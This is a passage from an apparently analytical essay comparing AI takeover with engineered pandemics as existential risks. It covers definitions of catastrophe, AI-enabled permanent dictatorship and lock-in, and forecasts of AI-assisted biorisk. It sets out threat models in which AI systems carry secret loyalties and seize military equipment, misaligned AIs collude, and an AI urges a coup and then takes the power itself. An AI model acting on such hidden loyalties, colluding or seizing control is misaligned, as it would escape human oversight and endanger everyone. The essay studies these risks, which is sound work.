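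Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, give another reason to worry about a future under human control. If we create AIs that merit moral consideration, they argue, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also preventing unaligned ones from threatening humanity. A civilisation that stayed in control by mistreating trillions of digital minds might not be worth much.

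Pessimism about humans makes replacement by AI look less bad, but it makes other catastrophes look less bad too. If a human future has almost no expected value, a pandemic that kills everyone also destroys almost nothing of value, and Greaves's definition, which uses extinction as its benchmark, stops working. To count pandemics but not takeovers as existential catastrophes, one has to think that the human future is well worth having and that the AIs' future would have much of the same value. JKM doubts that human survival is clearly good, and so gives little support to the first claim.

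### Would accidental values be good ones?

The most basic doubt is whether AIs that replaced us would be conscious, and so able to benefit. Shiller calls it "very reasonable" to think that we could never know whether artificial minds exist. Behaviour is weak evidence, since an AI that has learned from human writing could describe joy and pain convincingly whether or not it felt them. A commenter on Barnett's essay pointed out that many people who expect disaster think of intelligence as a general ability to achieve goals, which an AI could have without consciousness, joy or curiosity. On that view, octopuses show that evolution can produce consciousness more than once, but not that every capable planner is conscious.

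If the AIs were sentient, they might still suffer. Evolution probably gave animals pain because it guides behaviour, and an AI that wanted obedient worker programs might find pain useful for the same reason. An AI indifferent to suffering would have no motive to avoid this. The commenter similarly argued that an AI civilisation would probably spend more time producing things than consuming them, and that fear and stress could be useful in production.

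Another general argument is that values picked up by accident would produce little good. A universe full of flourishing lives is hard to build, and we should expect agents who are trying to build one to produce much more flourishing than agents who create it as a by-product. In the discussion of his 2018 post, Christiano considered an AI whose goal is to make some kind of object that happens to be conscious and have valuable experiences. He thought even this would probably fail to produce significant value, because nobody would be optimising for value.

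Barnett's best reply is that AI values wouldn't be random, because developers train AIs largely on human data. Human values aren't an ideal standard either. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists, and doubt that we should align AIs with human preferences. Evolution also shaped our values by selecting for survival, regardless of whether they were good.

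These replies show that an AI future might have considerable value, but not that it would have about as much as a human one. Even if most people spent their wealth selfishly, a small minority who deliberately used distant galaxies to create good lives could account for most of the value in a human future. An AI future would be comparably valuable only if some of the AIs did the same, and AIs that had seized power would be less likely than average to care about others.

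A commenter on Barnett's essay raised Christiano's point about keeping options open. If people stay in control, they can still give AIs the future later if AIs turn out to deserve it, but they can't take control back once they have lost it. Barnett replied that this assumes human values are special. He argued that humans won't live forever either, so the choice is between being replaced by AI and being replaced by the next generation of humans. Another commenter agreed that keeping options open is valuable only if the people in charge would choose reasonably, but was more optimistic that they would. Barnett's comparison seems weak because successive generations can correct their predecessors' mistakes, while an AI that held all power might never let anyone correct its own.

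### What living people would lose

The argument so far has been impartial between humans and machines, but many people aren't. In a reply to JKM, Nick Laing wrote that he was very happy for longtermists to have a special bias towards humans and didn't think the bias was well hidden. Barnett calls concern for the species itself "human species preservationism" and rejects it as speciesist. Shiller compares attachment to our species to bias in favour of our own sex or race.

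Those comparisons assume that favouring humans is a prejudice, which is the point in dispute. People also care more about their own children than about strangers, and few would call that prejudice. Partiality doesn't require a new definition of existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord let "value" mean whatever we care about, so someone who cares ten times as much about a human future as about an equally happy machine future can value the machine future at a tenth of the human one. A takeover by those machines would then count as an existential catastrophe at any α below 90%.

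A separate objection is that a takeover would wrong the people it killed or displaced, whatever came afterwards. Carlsmith's worry that people would lose control before they understood their options is partly about this. In an impartial sum of well-being, the wrong counts for almost nothing, because eight billion deaths are so few beside the future lives in Bostrom's estimate that a slightly better machine civilisation would outweigh them. Many people will see this as a reason to distrust the sum. Greaves leaves room for their view by allowing that a large enough loss of some value other than welfare could in principle make an event an existential catastrophe. But if the wrong were not comparable in size to the loss of the whole future, the takeover would be an atrocity and not an existential catastrophe.

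The philosopher Émile Torres rejects the framework. In Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* (2023), Torres argues that we should care about existential risk only in the sense of human extinction, which matters because everyone, including you and your family, would die a terrible death. Torres doesn't think it would be a moral catastrophe if the enormous numbers of digital people some specialists hope for never came to exist. Torres sees the specialists' utopia as a narrow, Western vision that ignores Muslim, feminist and many other ideas of a good future, and believes most of humanity would lose if anyone achieved it.

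On this view, successors can't compensate for a takeover that kills everyone. But this doesn't make AI takeover rank first, because Torres also finds no plausible account of how an AI could kill everyone. Torres's reason, that everyone would die terribly, also doesn't apply to the gradual, voluntary dwindling of humanity that Shiller describes. Someone who opposes that dwindling too needs another reason, such as the value of humanity itself.

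Barnett shares some of this focus on living people, though he draws very different conclusions. He thinks human extinction from AI would be bad mainly because everyone alive would die. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) justifies faster AI development largely by its benefits to billions of people alive today, such as better medicine and greater prosperity. If only living people matter, a takeover and a pandemic that each kill everyone are about equally bad, and the value of the machines' civilisation is irrelevant. The ranking then depends on how likely each hazard is to kill people and how many it would kill.

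### Counting only the end of intelligent life

The definition most favourable to AI counts an event as an existential catastrophe only if it ends intelligent life that came from Earth, sentient or not. Under this definition, a takeover scores 0 as long as the machines last, even if they kill everyone and feel nothing. A galaxy of unconscious paperclip factories would count as a success, so the definition is a poor guide for anyone who cares about well-being. However, forecasters can apply it without judging which futures are good.

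In May 2026 comments under Hutchinson's essay, William MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1%. He expects AI to expand into space in essentially all the futures where it disempowers humanity, and he counts such AI as Earth-originating life. He also thinks that if a biological catastrophe killed all humans, another species capable of technology would probably evolve while the Earth was still habitable.

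MacAskill put the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affects the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation at over 50%. This is far higher than his figure of below 1% because the two measure different things. The larger figure includes changes for the better, so it isn't an estimate of existential risk. He would also give a lower number for events whose effects we could predict, because the long-run effects of an action are so hard to foresee. He didn't divide either figure by cause, but his reasoning implies that takeover contributes almost nothing to the smaller one. By contrast, he describes AI safety as being about who guides the future, which is what the larger figure is about.

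The pandemic's score under this definition depends on how likely intelligence is to evolve again. Harling (2020) argues in *X-risks to all life v. to humans* that a catastrophe's effect on other species matters for this reason and could change which risks deserve priority. A disease that infected only humans would leave chimpanzees alive, and their ancestors separated from ours several million years ago. Humans appeared about 66 million years after the asteroid that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and the Earth may stay habitable for complex life for another half a billion years or more.

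That makes re-evolution plausible, but we can't infer how likely it is from our own history, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it almost never does. A new species might also struggle to industrialise with less coal within reach, or might destroy itself with the same technologies. Some pathogens would also threaten more species than others. Someone replying to MacAskill asked whether his figure allowed for mirror life, which could kill animals and plants as well as people.

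It is also debatable whether a new species should count at all. *Existential risks are not just about humanity* quotes Bostrom's 2009 remark that the fate of such a species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity", but favors the wording humanity and its descendants. AIs that people built could be descendants in that sense, while an intelligent species that evolved from chimpanzees would not be. This combination makes pandemics rank highest relative to AI takeover, because takeovers that leave lasting machines no longer count as existential catastrophes, while every pandemic that kills everyone still does.

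Even so, takeover wouldn't necessarily rank below pandemics. Some AIs might kill everyone before they could maintain their own power stations and factories, and then break down. Suppose takeover has a 10% chance, extinction from an engineered pandemic has the 1% chance that the tournament's biology experts gave it, and intelligence has a 50% chance of evolving again. There is then a 0.5% chance that a pandemic ends intelligent life on Earth for good, and takeover outranks it only if more than one takeover in 20 does the same. With the superforecasters' 0.01% for the pandemic, the threshold falls to one in 2,000.

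Re-evolution has the opposite effect under the expected-value definition. Greaves measures every event against the immediate extinction of humanity, so a pandemic that kills everyone still counts even if another species is likely to replace us, but an AI takeover has to leave a better future to avoid counting. Suppose today's expected value is 100, and extinction would leave 40 because a new species might evolve and flourish. Extinction then destroys 60, so when α is 90%, an event counts if it destroys more than 54. A takeover must therefore leave at least 46 to avoid counting, compared with 10 if nothing would replace us. An AI that fills the Earth with lifeless machinery would also stop any new species from evolving, so it would destroy all 100.

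## Permanent dictatorship and other lock-in made possible by AI

A small group that used AI to rule the world forever might not want to kill anyone. Its rule would not count toward the risk from AI under the extinction-only definition, but it could be an existential catastrophe under any definition based on the value of the future. This is the main reason to think that AI's lead over other risks is larger under such definitions. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes life under a permanent totalitarian regime as being as bad as extinction or worse. It adds that most, and possibly all, plausible routes to such a regime depend on advanced AI.

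Counting permanent dictatorship as an existential catastrophe adds much less to the risk from pandemics than to the risk from AI. The economist Bryan Caplan worries that fear of threats such as pandemics could push governments into mass surveillance, which a dictator could later take over. But that route is indirect, and Caplan thinks fear of AI could have the same effect.

### How AI could keep a regime in power

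Totalitarian regimes have so far fallen to foreign enemies, to resistance at home, or to changes that followed a leader's death. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea for more than 75. A regime would have to overcome all three threats to achieve lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse.

Even a powerful dictator currently needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could remove that obstacle. A leader could openly deploy AI systems loyal only to the leader. Someone could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's.

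Davidson describes the first route in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. A president demands that a new robot army obey the commander-in-chief, perhaps citing an emergency, and dismisses the officers who object. The robots later surround the seat of government and suppress protests, and AI systems do the jobs of people who go on strike. Davidson thinks the crucial change comes when machines can fully replace people in the government and the armed forces. Until then, AI only makes the leader's human helpers more productive, and they can still stop cooperating.

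AI systems with secret loyalties would suit the head of an AI company better than a head of state. The company's systems would behave normally while they designed military equipment for the government, then seize control of it on the company's behalf. A group could also gain exclusive access to advanced AI by automating AI research. Davidson imagines going from roughly a thousand top researchers to millions of automated ones, which could turn a small lead into a huge one before anyone else could respond.

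The leaders of a coup in one country would still have foreign enemies. 80,000 Hours suggests that the first state to control superintelligent AI might become more powerful than the rest of the world combined, and might only need to threaten its rivals. It could then monitor their technology and attack anyone who began to catch up.

The last obstacle to a permanent dictatorship would be the leader's death. AI might help to extend the leader's life, or it could carry on the leader's policies afterwards. The most detailed study is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, which appears on the website of Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works. Computers can copy digital information exactly and use error correction to repair any damage, so a regime could store a detailed record of its goals in many places and check its AI systems against it, instead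 of relying on human heirs, who reinterpret what they inherit. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that institutions built on such systems could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

The claim is about technical feasibility and assumes that developers can make AI reliably pursue the goals they give it. If they can, an AI takeover is also less likely. Progress on alignment could therefore lower the risk of AI takeover while giving would-be dictators a more dependable tool.

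### Would it really be permanent?

Political scientists who study today's autocracies doubt that AI makes these regimes secure. Jie (Jason) Lian, a research fellow at Harvard, pointed out in the *Journal of Democracy* in October 2026 that surveillance doesn't enforce anything by itself. The people who carry out a regime's orders can still shirk, disobey or defect.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a trade-off for regimes that use AI to predict who will oppose them. A low threshold for calling someone risky leads the regime to punish many innocent people and provokes a backlash, while a high one misses real opponents. Opponents can use AI too. In Truex's *Will AI create permanent dictatorships*, the political scientist Molly Roberts recalls that people once expected social media to favour democracy, and that it has helped both protesters and governments.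 She expects much the same of AI.

These are good reasons to doubt that surveillance alone will produce a permanent dictatorship. They are weaker against the regime Davidson describes, which would have no human enforcers who could defect and would depend little on its subjects' goodwill. The disagreement is largely about whether machines will ever completely replace human enforcers, and whether opponents would let a regime reach that point.

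Even then, permanence is a very demanding standard. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each century would last about 10,000 years on average. That would be horrific, but it is only a hundred-thousandth of the billion years Bostrom used to estimate what is at stake. If humanity then recovered fully, nearly all of its potential would have survived. For the regime to have only a 1% chance of falling over the whole billion years, its chance of falling each century would have to be about one in a billion. No human institution has been anywhere near that stable, so the case for lock-in depends heavily on the claim that AI can preserve goals almost perfectly.

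A temporary dictatorship could still do permanent damage if it caused human extinction, or if it settled other planets in a way its successors could not undo. People who give probabilities for lock-in often mean periods far shorter than forever. 80,000 Hours reports Caplan's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government emerges in the next thousand years and lasts at least another thousand. A regime that lasted only a thousand years would be an endurable disaster in Bostrom's terms.

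Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history, but he acknowledges that the evidence for lock-in is thin. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he identifies lock-in as a weak point of his argument and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Greaves's two dictatorships

If no regime is certain to last, a definition of existential catastrophe has to specify how much chance of escape it allows. Greaves tests this with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its technology makes it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it.

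The regime has destroyed none of humanity's potential if that means the best future still possible. Expected value gives a very different answer. Suppose the future was worth 100 before the takeover and would be worth 100 again after an escape, while a future under the regime is worth 2 and extinction is worth 0. Expected value after the takeover is

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2 ≈ 3

so the takeover has destroyed about 97% of it. That is enough to count as an existential catastrophe whether the threshold α is 50% or 90%.

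With the same values, the regime would count at 90% only if the chance of escape were below about 8%, and at 50% only if it were below about 49%. The expected-value definition requires only a sufficiently poor chance of recovery, so the objection that no regime is truly permanent does not defeat it. It matters whether people mean the chance of escape per century or over the whole future, because a 1% chance per century is close to certainty over a billion years.

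If people escaped, Greaves would call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", a term she takes from Cotton-Barratt and Ord for an event that raises expected value by as much as an existential catastrophe lowers it. She would not have to call the takeover harmless, and avoiding it would still have been worth almost any effort, given what people knew at the time.

Her other case, "Secret lock-in", concerns when the catastrophe happens. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people. They organise a resistance and reasonably expect to win within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has already made the regime permanent. Only the dictators' inner circle knows this, so people might go on hoping for the rest of human history.

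Cases like this led Greaves to judge an event by what it would cause, not by what news of it would reveal. On that test the takeover is the catastrophe, because discovering the truth wouldn't make the regime more durable. She also considers using the objective chance that the regime will fall, which could be close to zero even if nobody had evidence of this.

A similar puzzle arises with catastrophes that everyone knows about. If an unbreakable regime had taken over in 2010, people in 2023 would already have low expectations, so the takeover would not reduce them further. Greaves suggests judging the event by the probabilities that held before it happened.

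Secret lock-in makes existential risks harder to rank. The public might not learn for centuries that a dictatorship had become permanent, whereas the few survivors of a pandemic would know what had happened. A forecasting question about whether an existential catastrophe had happened by 2100 could therefore be wrongly answered "no". Forecasters who expect to be judged by visible events have a reason to give dictatorship too low a probability.

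### "AI" gains, but "AI takeover" may not

Because humans would hold the power, a dictatorship of this kind counts towards the total risk from AI but not towards the risk of AI takeover. A definition of existential catastrophe that includes such dictatorships therefore widens AI's lead over pandemics, but it also adds a risk that could rank above AI takeover.

How closely human dictatorship rivals AI takeover as a risk depends on very uncertain estimates. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1% over roughly the next century, and its *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024) gives the writer's own estimate as "much less than 1%". Adding a full percentage point to Ord's 10% for unaligned AI would barely change its lead over his 3.3% for engineered pandemics. Ranked separately, human dictatorship would fall well below both.

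The low total depends partly on a guess that a dictator who had the technology and tried to entrench permanent rule would have only a 5% chance of success. 80,000 Hours says this figure could be much higher or lower. Raising it to 50% would multiply the total by ten, and human dictatorship might then rank first or close to it.

Davidson gives a higher figure for a less extreme event. He guesses that there is about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years, compared with about 2% from existing political trends without AI. Most such coups might never lead to a permanent world government. If s is the share that become existential catastrophes, they outrank AI takeover when

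0.10 × s > the probability of an existentially catastrophic AI takeover.

On Ord's 10% estimate for AI takeover, AI-enabled coups cannot be the larger existential risk. On Carlsmith's original 5%, they would be larger only if more than half of them qualified as existential catastrophes. At 1%, more than a tenth would be enough. The calculation understates the danger from humans because it leaves out coups elsewhere and rulers who already have absolute power and don't need a coup. But on the published estimates, humans who seize power with AI pose a larger risk than AI takeover only if takeover is fairly unlikely or lock-in is much easier than 80,000 Hours thinks.

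Davidson argues that a coup becomes harder if several companies or governments have equally advanced AI systems, because people from different projects would have to conspire. Misaligned AI systems might collude more easily than people, since a flaw in common training methods could make many of them misaligned at once.

A human coup can also lead to AI takeover. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, the online post about the 2025 report, argued that people attempting a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power, because they would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other humans to control it. Davidson also finds it plausible that an AI could encourage an ambitious leader to seize power and then take that power for itself. Such cases count as AI takeover even though a human coup came first, because AI takeover is defined by who ends up in control.

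Gradual disempowerment is a borderline case. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humans could permanently lose influence without any AI planning to take it. Companies that replaced people with AI would outcompete those that didn't. States funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent their citizens. People might remain rich but have little say over the economy's direction, or competition for land and energy might leave them unable to afford basic necessities.

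Kulveit and colleagues count even the comfortable version as an enormous loss of human potential. A strict definition of AI takeover would exclude it because nobody seizes power, but a looser one would include it because AI systems that no human group controls would end up running nearly everything. Including it would help keep AI takeover ranked above human dictatorship under a potential-based definition. Under an extinction-based definition, it would add to the risk from AI takeover only if people eventually died out.

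### How bad would the rulers be?

A potential-based score also depends on what the rulers do with the future. A dictator who wanted most people to live well could preserve enough of the future's value that the takeover would fall short of a high α, even with no chance of escape.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would do less damage than a human one. He compares the kinds of humans and AIs that would seize power, since both are likely to be worse than average. A human who seized power might be vengeful or sadistic. For an AI to seize power, the training meant to keep it under human control must have failed, but the training meant to give it good values might have partly worked.

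Davidson also gives reasons for doubt. We know much less about the range of values an AI might have. Future systems may spend most of their training on tasks that reward productivity rather than kindness, and might use the future for something mostly worthless to people. A human dictator, by contrast, would have less reason to mistreat anyone once power was secure and resources were plentiful. Davidson thinks even ten rulers would be better than one, since they would bring more moral views and have to compromise.

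Davidson's conclusion seems to depend too much on how well today's AI systems behave, given that the AI in question has just overthrown humanity. But a permanent human dictatorship is not obviously milder than AI takeover, and someone who agrees with Davidson could rank dictatorship first by expected loss even if AI takeover were somewhat more likely.

People with more demanding values would count many other futures as lost. In a comment on Hutchinson's essay, Rafael Ruiz contrasts "easygoing" views, on which ordinary good human lives achieve most of what is possible, with "fussy" ones, on which a good future has to be close to the best possible. On a fussy view, a free and prosperous world that settled space under slightly wrong principles might lose most of its potential even without a dictator. If AI helped lock in those principles, counting that loss would raise the score for "AI" but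 not for "AI takeover". It would also make the "AI" score depend almost entirely on the forecaster's ethics.

### Why attention moved away from extinction

In her May 2026 essay, Hutchinson observed that longtermists had become much more concerned about outcomes that leave people alive, especially extreme concentration of power. She found this puzzling because extinction is clearly permanent, while it is very hard to predictably affect the world trillions of years from now in any other way.

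She found three developments that might justify the change. Alignment looks more promising than some people expected, because current AI understands human requests fairly well and tends to have goals that people can recognise. AI has advanced quickly but without sudden jumps, so ambitious people have time to plan how to use it, while governments may not have time to adapt. American politics also looks less able to restrain such people, because the federal government seems unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

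Other causes would explain the change without justifying it. Turmoil on OpenAI's board made the struggle for power inside AI companies more vivid, and political division in the United States made defending democracy feel more urgent. Campaigners also had an incentive to emphasise dictatorship, because fewer people find extinction plausible. Hutchinson gave somewhat more priority to non-extinction risks than before, but worried that she was partly following the crowd. She was still not sure that human concentration of power was about as dangerous as AI takeover.

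William MacAskill's reply included a poll he had run at the February 2026 Summit on Existential Security, separate from the survey of 59 attendees. Sixteen people ranked nine areas of work by where they would assign a highly capable person who could be productive in any of them. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. AI's effects on knowledge and decision-making tied for third with governance after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and biorisk came fifth.

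The poll asked about priorities rather than probabilities, so respondents may have put concentration of power first because it gets less attention, even if they thought AI takeover more likely. MacAskill estimated that AI safety still receives roughly 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from the effective altruism and AI safety communities as concentration of power does. He also warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative.

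Several readers questioned Hutchinson's assumption that extinction is special. Ben Millwood pointed out that preventing extinction now has a lasting effect only if the risk later falls and stays very low, since otherwise humanity dies out later. People who expect the risk to fall often argue that space settlement would put some settlers beyond the reach of any single disaster. But Millwood argued that settlement could protect ideas and social structures in the same way, including bad ones. Another reader thought this might lock in the values of the first missions to other galaxies. Hutchinson replied that later, faster probes could overtake the first ones, though she accepted that a sudden acceleration in technology might change that.

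## Whether a pandemic made with AI counts as an AI catastrophe

Humans who use AI to seize permanent power add to the risk from "AI" but not to the risk of AI takeover. The same is true of humans who use AI to start a pandemic, but engineered pandemics already have their own entry in the ranking. Whether AI or engineered pandemics rank first therefore depends on the attribution rule, which determines how to classify a catastrophe with several causes, as well as on the definition of existential catastrophe.

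### Three cases and three rules

AI could contribute to a pandemic that kills everyone in at least three ways. A person might make a pathogen with an AI model's help and then release it. An AI seeking power might release one itself. Or AI might speed up biological research in general, so that more laboratories do dangerous work and one of them has an accident.

An attribution rule could assign a catastrophe to the immediate cause of death, to the agent who made the decision, or to every factor without which the catastrophe would not have happened.

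| Case | Immediate cause | Deciding agent | Every necessary factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person makes a pathogen with an AI model's help | Pandemic | Pandemic | Both, if the person would have failed without the model |
| A power-seeking AI releases a pathogen | Pandemic | AI | Both, if the AI had no other way to kill everyone |
| AI speeds up biology and an accident follows | Pandemic | Pandemic | Both, if the work would not have happened without AI |

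Where the deciding agent is human, the table leaves the event under engineered pandemics, because these rankings have no entry for "people".

The immediate-cause rule is the easiest to apply, since investigators could identify an engineered pathogen without knowing who released it. But it makes AI's score depend on which weapon an AI uses. If a power-seeking AI killed everyone with a pathogen, the catastrophe would add to the score for pandemics and not to the score for AI. If it used nuclear missiles, the catastrophe would count as nuclear war.

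Attributing a catastrophe to the agent that decided to cause it fits ordinary ideas about responsibility, but works badly for accidents, where nobody decided to kill anyone. The table counts the accident under pandemics because people chose to run the laboratory. That will be harder to justify if AI systems choose the experiments. NTI's *Risky Business*, a review of trends by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, finds that automated laboratories may within a decade allow research with no humans involved.

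The necessary-factor rule measures how much safer the world would be without a given hazard. It is stricter than it sounds, because it would not attribute a pandemic to an AI model that only saved a competent attacker some time. It also ignores the pandemics that AI prevents. The faster biological research that leads to an accident might also produce a vaccine that stops a different outbreak, so counting only the accidents overstates AI's overall effect on the risk.

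### Counting one event twice

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe this century is 5%, divided among five possibilities that cannot happen together. The numbers are invented.

- 2%: AI takes over and kills everyone without using a pathogen
- 1%: AI takes over by releasing a pathogen that kills everyone
- 1%: a person kills everyone with a pathogen that they could not have made without AI
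- 0.5%: everyone dies after an accident that would not have happened without AI
- 0.5%: an engineered pandemic kills everyone and AI plays no part

If the AI in the second possibility could not have won without the pathogen, the three rules give these scores:

| Rule | AI | Engineered pandemics | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate cause | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Deciding agent | 3% | 2% | 5% |
| Every necessary factor | 4.5% | 3% | 7.5% |

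Pandemics rank first under the immediate-cause rule and AI ranks first under the other two, although the definition and the forecasts are the same throughout. Under the necessary-factor rule, the entries add up to more than the total risk because 2.5 percentage points appear in both columns. To recover the total, we have to subtract the overlap:

P(AI or pandemic) = P(AI) + P(pandemic) − P(both) = 4.5% + 3% − 2.5% = 5%

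Each entry still correctly gives the risk that would be avoided in a world without that cause, which is 4.5 points for AI and 3 points for engineered pathogens. But the entries are not shares of one total.

Splitting the probability of each shared event between AI and pandemics would make the risks add up correctly again, but any split would be fairly arbitrary. Listing "pandemics that AI made possible" separately seems better, because readers could then add them to either hazard and see whether the ranking changes.

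### What the tournament asked

The 2022 forecasting tournament did not have a separate entry for pandemics made with AI. According to Hadshar, forecasters were asked how likely AI was to "cause" extinction. How much AI would have to contribute is unclear from that wording alone. Some forecasters named biological weapons as a way AI could cause extinction, so they were counting the release of such weapons by an AI under "AI".

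The pathogen questions divided the risk by whether the pathogen was genetically engineered, which is closest to the immediate-cause rule. A catastrophe caused by an engineered pathogen that an AI released could therefore count as both an engineered-pathogen catastrophe and an AI catastrophe.

The biology experts may have counted a pandemic made with AI under pathogens. Williams notes that their overall estimates for deaths from pathogens were higher than the superforecasters', but their estimates for particular routes, such as laboratory leaks and attacks by states or other groups, were similar. One explanation she offers is that the experts were also thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen on purpose, and assumed that an AI would not count as a "non-state actor". The tournament defined that term as an individual, group or organisation without official ties to a government.

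The totals show no obvious double counting. The superforecasters' medians for mass death from each hazard add up to about 8%, which is less than their median of 9.05% on a separate question about mass death from all causes. Double counting would tend to push the sum above the total. But medians don't have to add up, and the total also covers hazards that had no question of their own, so some double counting is still possible.

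### Sorting by intention or by outcome

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses a version of the deciding-agent rule. It sorts events in which AI helps to kill all or almost all humans by who intended to kill: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or AI itself. Intending to kill only some people is enough if almost everyone dies as a result.

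In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, robotics companies become self-sufficient and end up in armed conflict with governments. One company secretly develops a biological weapon and a vaccine for its own staff, releases the pathogen, and tries to bargain with the vaccine. The bargaining fails, and most humans die. Critch and Tsimerman attribute the deaths to an institution. The catastrophe would count as a pandemic under the immediate-cause rule, and also as an AI catastrophe under the necessary-factor rule, because the company's robots made both the conflict and the weapons programme possible.

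Some events fit several categories, so Critch and Tsimerman suggest assigning each event to the first category on their list that fits. This prevents double counting, but the result depends on the list's order. If a terrorist and a hostile AI worked together to kill everyone, the event would count under individuals because AI comes last, but it would count under AI if the list were reversed.

The category for catastrophes that AI intends doesn't match AI takeover either. In their example of an unintentional catastrophe, robots come to dominate the workforce and politics, cover farmland with solar panels, and leave most people to starve. AI systems then hold nearly all the power, but the event counts as unintentional because killing people was nobody's goal.

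*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates causes from outcomes. The causes include misaligned AI acting on its own, harmful human use, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes companies or states to deploy unsafe systems. The outcomes are human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and permanent human disempowerment. Both causes and outcomes can overlap, and the paper gives no probabilities.

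Keeping the two lists separate makes it easier to see how changing the definition affects the ranking. A pathogen made with AI could cause extinction or a permanent collapse, but it would not by itself leave a large, prosperous population without power. Misaligned AI could cause all three outcomes, so counting disempowerment as an existential catastrophe should raise its score much more than the score for misuse.

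### How much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic

The most detailed forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and again under thirteen scenarios in which large language models had gained particular abilities.

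The median expert's estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect this before 2030, but the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

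The share of this risk attributed to AI can depend heavily on the rule used. If the whole rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is due to AI, then AI is a necessary factor in 1.2 of the 1.5 points, or 80% of the risk. The immediate-cause rule would still count all 1.5 points as pandemic risk and none as AI risk. The 80% is only a rough guide, because the 0.3% already allows for some help from AI, and a world where models match virologists may also differ from ours in other ways.

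A later experiment suggests that the test was a poor guide to how much language models help in practice. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic laboratory tasks, and let about half of them use mid-2025 models. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that four people with the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% with the models and 12% without them.

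After seeing the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a repeat of the experiment found that models made novices five times as likely to succeed. The experiment had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit, and it provides little evidence about the much stronger models that companies have released since. Its participants were novices, while the people most able to cause a global catastrophe would probably have more training.

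Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) treats the model as able to give people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was not certain that the model could do this, but assumed so as a precaution. It called the catastrophic risk with safeguards in place "low, but still not negligible".

Anthropic also judged that the model could not yet replace the rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. It produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, and tended to make mistakes that only experts would notice. But the gap between models and these specialists may be shrinking. Anthropic had written in June that the same judgement about an earlier model, Mythos 5, was "much less clear" than before, and that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced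 attackers. New weapons matter more than known ones for existential risk, since a pathogen would probably have to be far worse than any in history to kill nearly everyone.

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service, MI5, also warned in October 2026 that AI could change the threat from biological weapons, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a design task from start to finish.

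People have already tried to use AI for worrying biological work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, it includes five cases in which researchers sought help with biological work that could aid weapons development. Such research can also have peaceful uses, so the cases don't establish that anyone was planning an attack. None of them involved Anthropic's most capable class of models.

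There is much less evidence about accidents. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from an industry group, describes AI speeding up discovery, design and experiments across biotechnology, but we can't infer from that how many more accidents to expect. Parry and colleagues' forecasts don't separate accidents from deliberate releases.

None of this evidence measures existential risk directly. AI might increase the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people fivefold without increasing the risk of extinction as much, because the skills novices lack may differ from those a team would need to kill everyone.

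### Why misuse is not takeover

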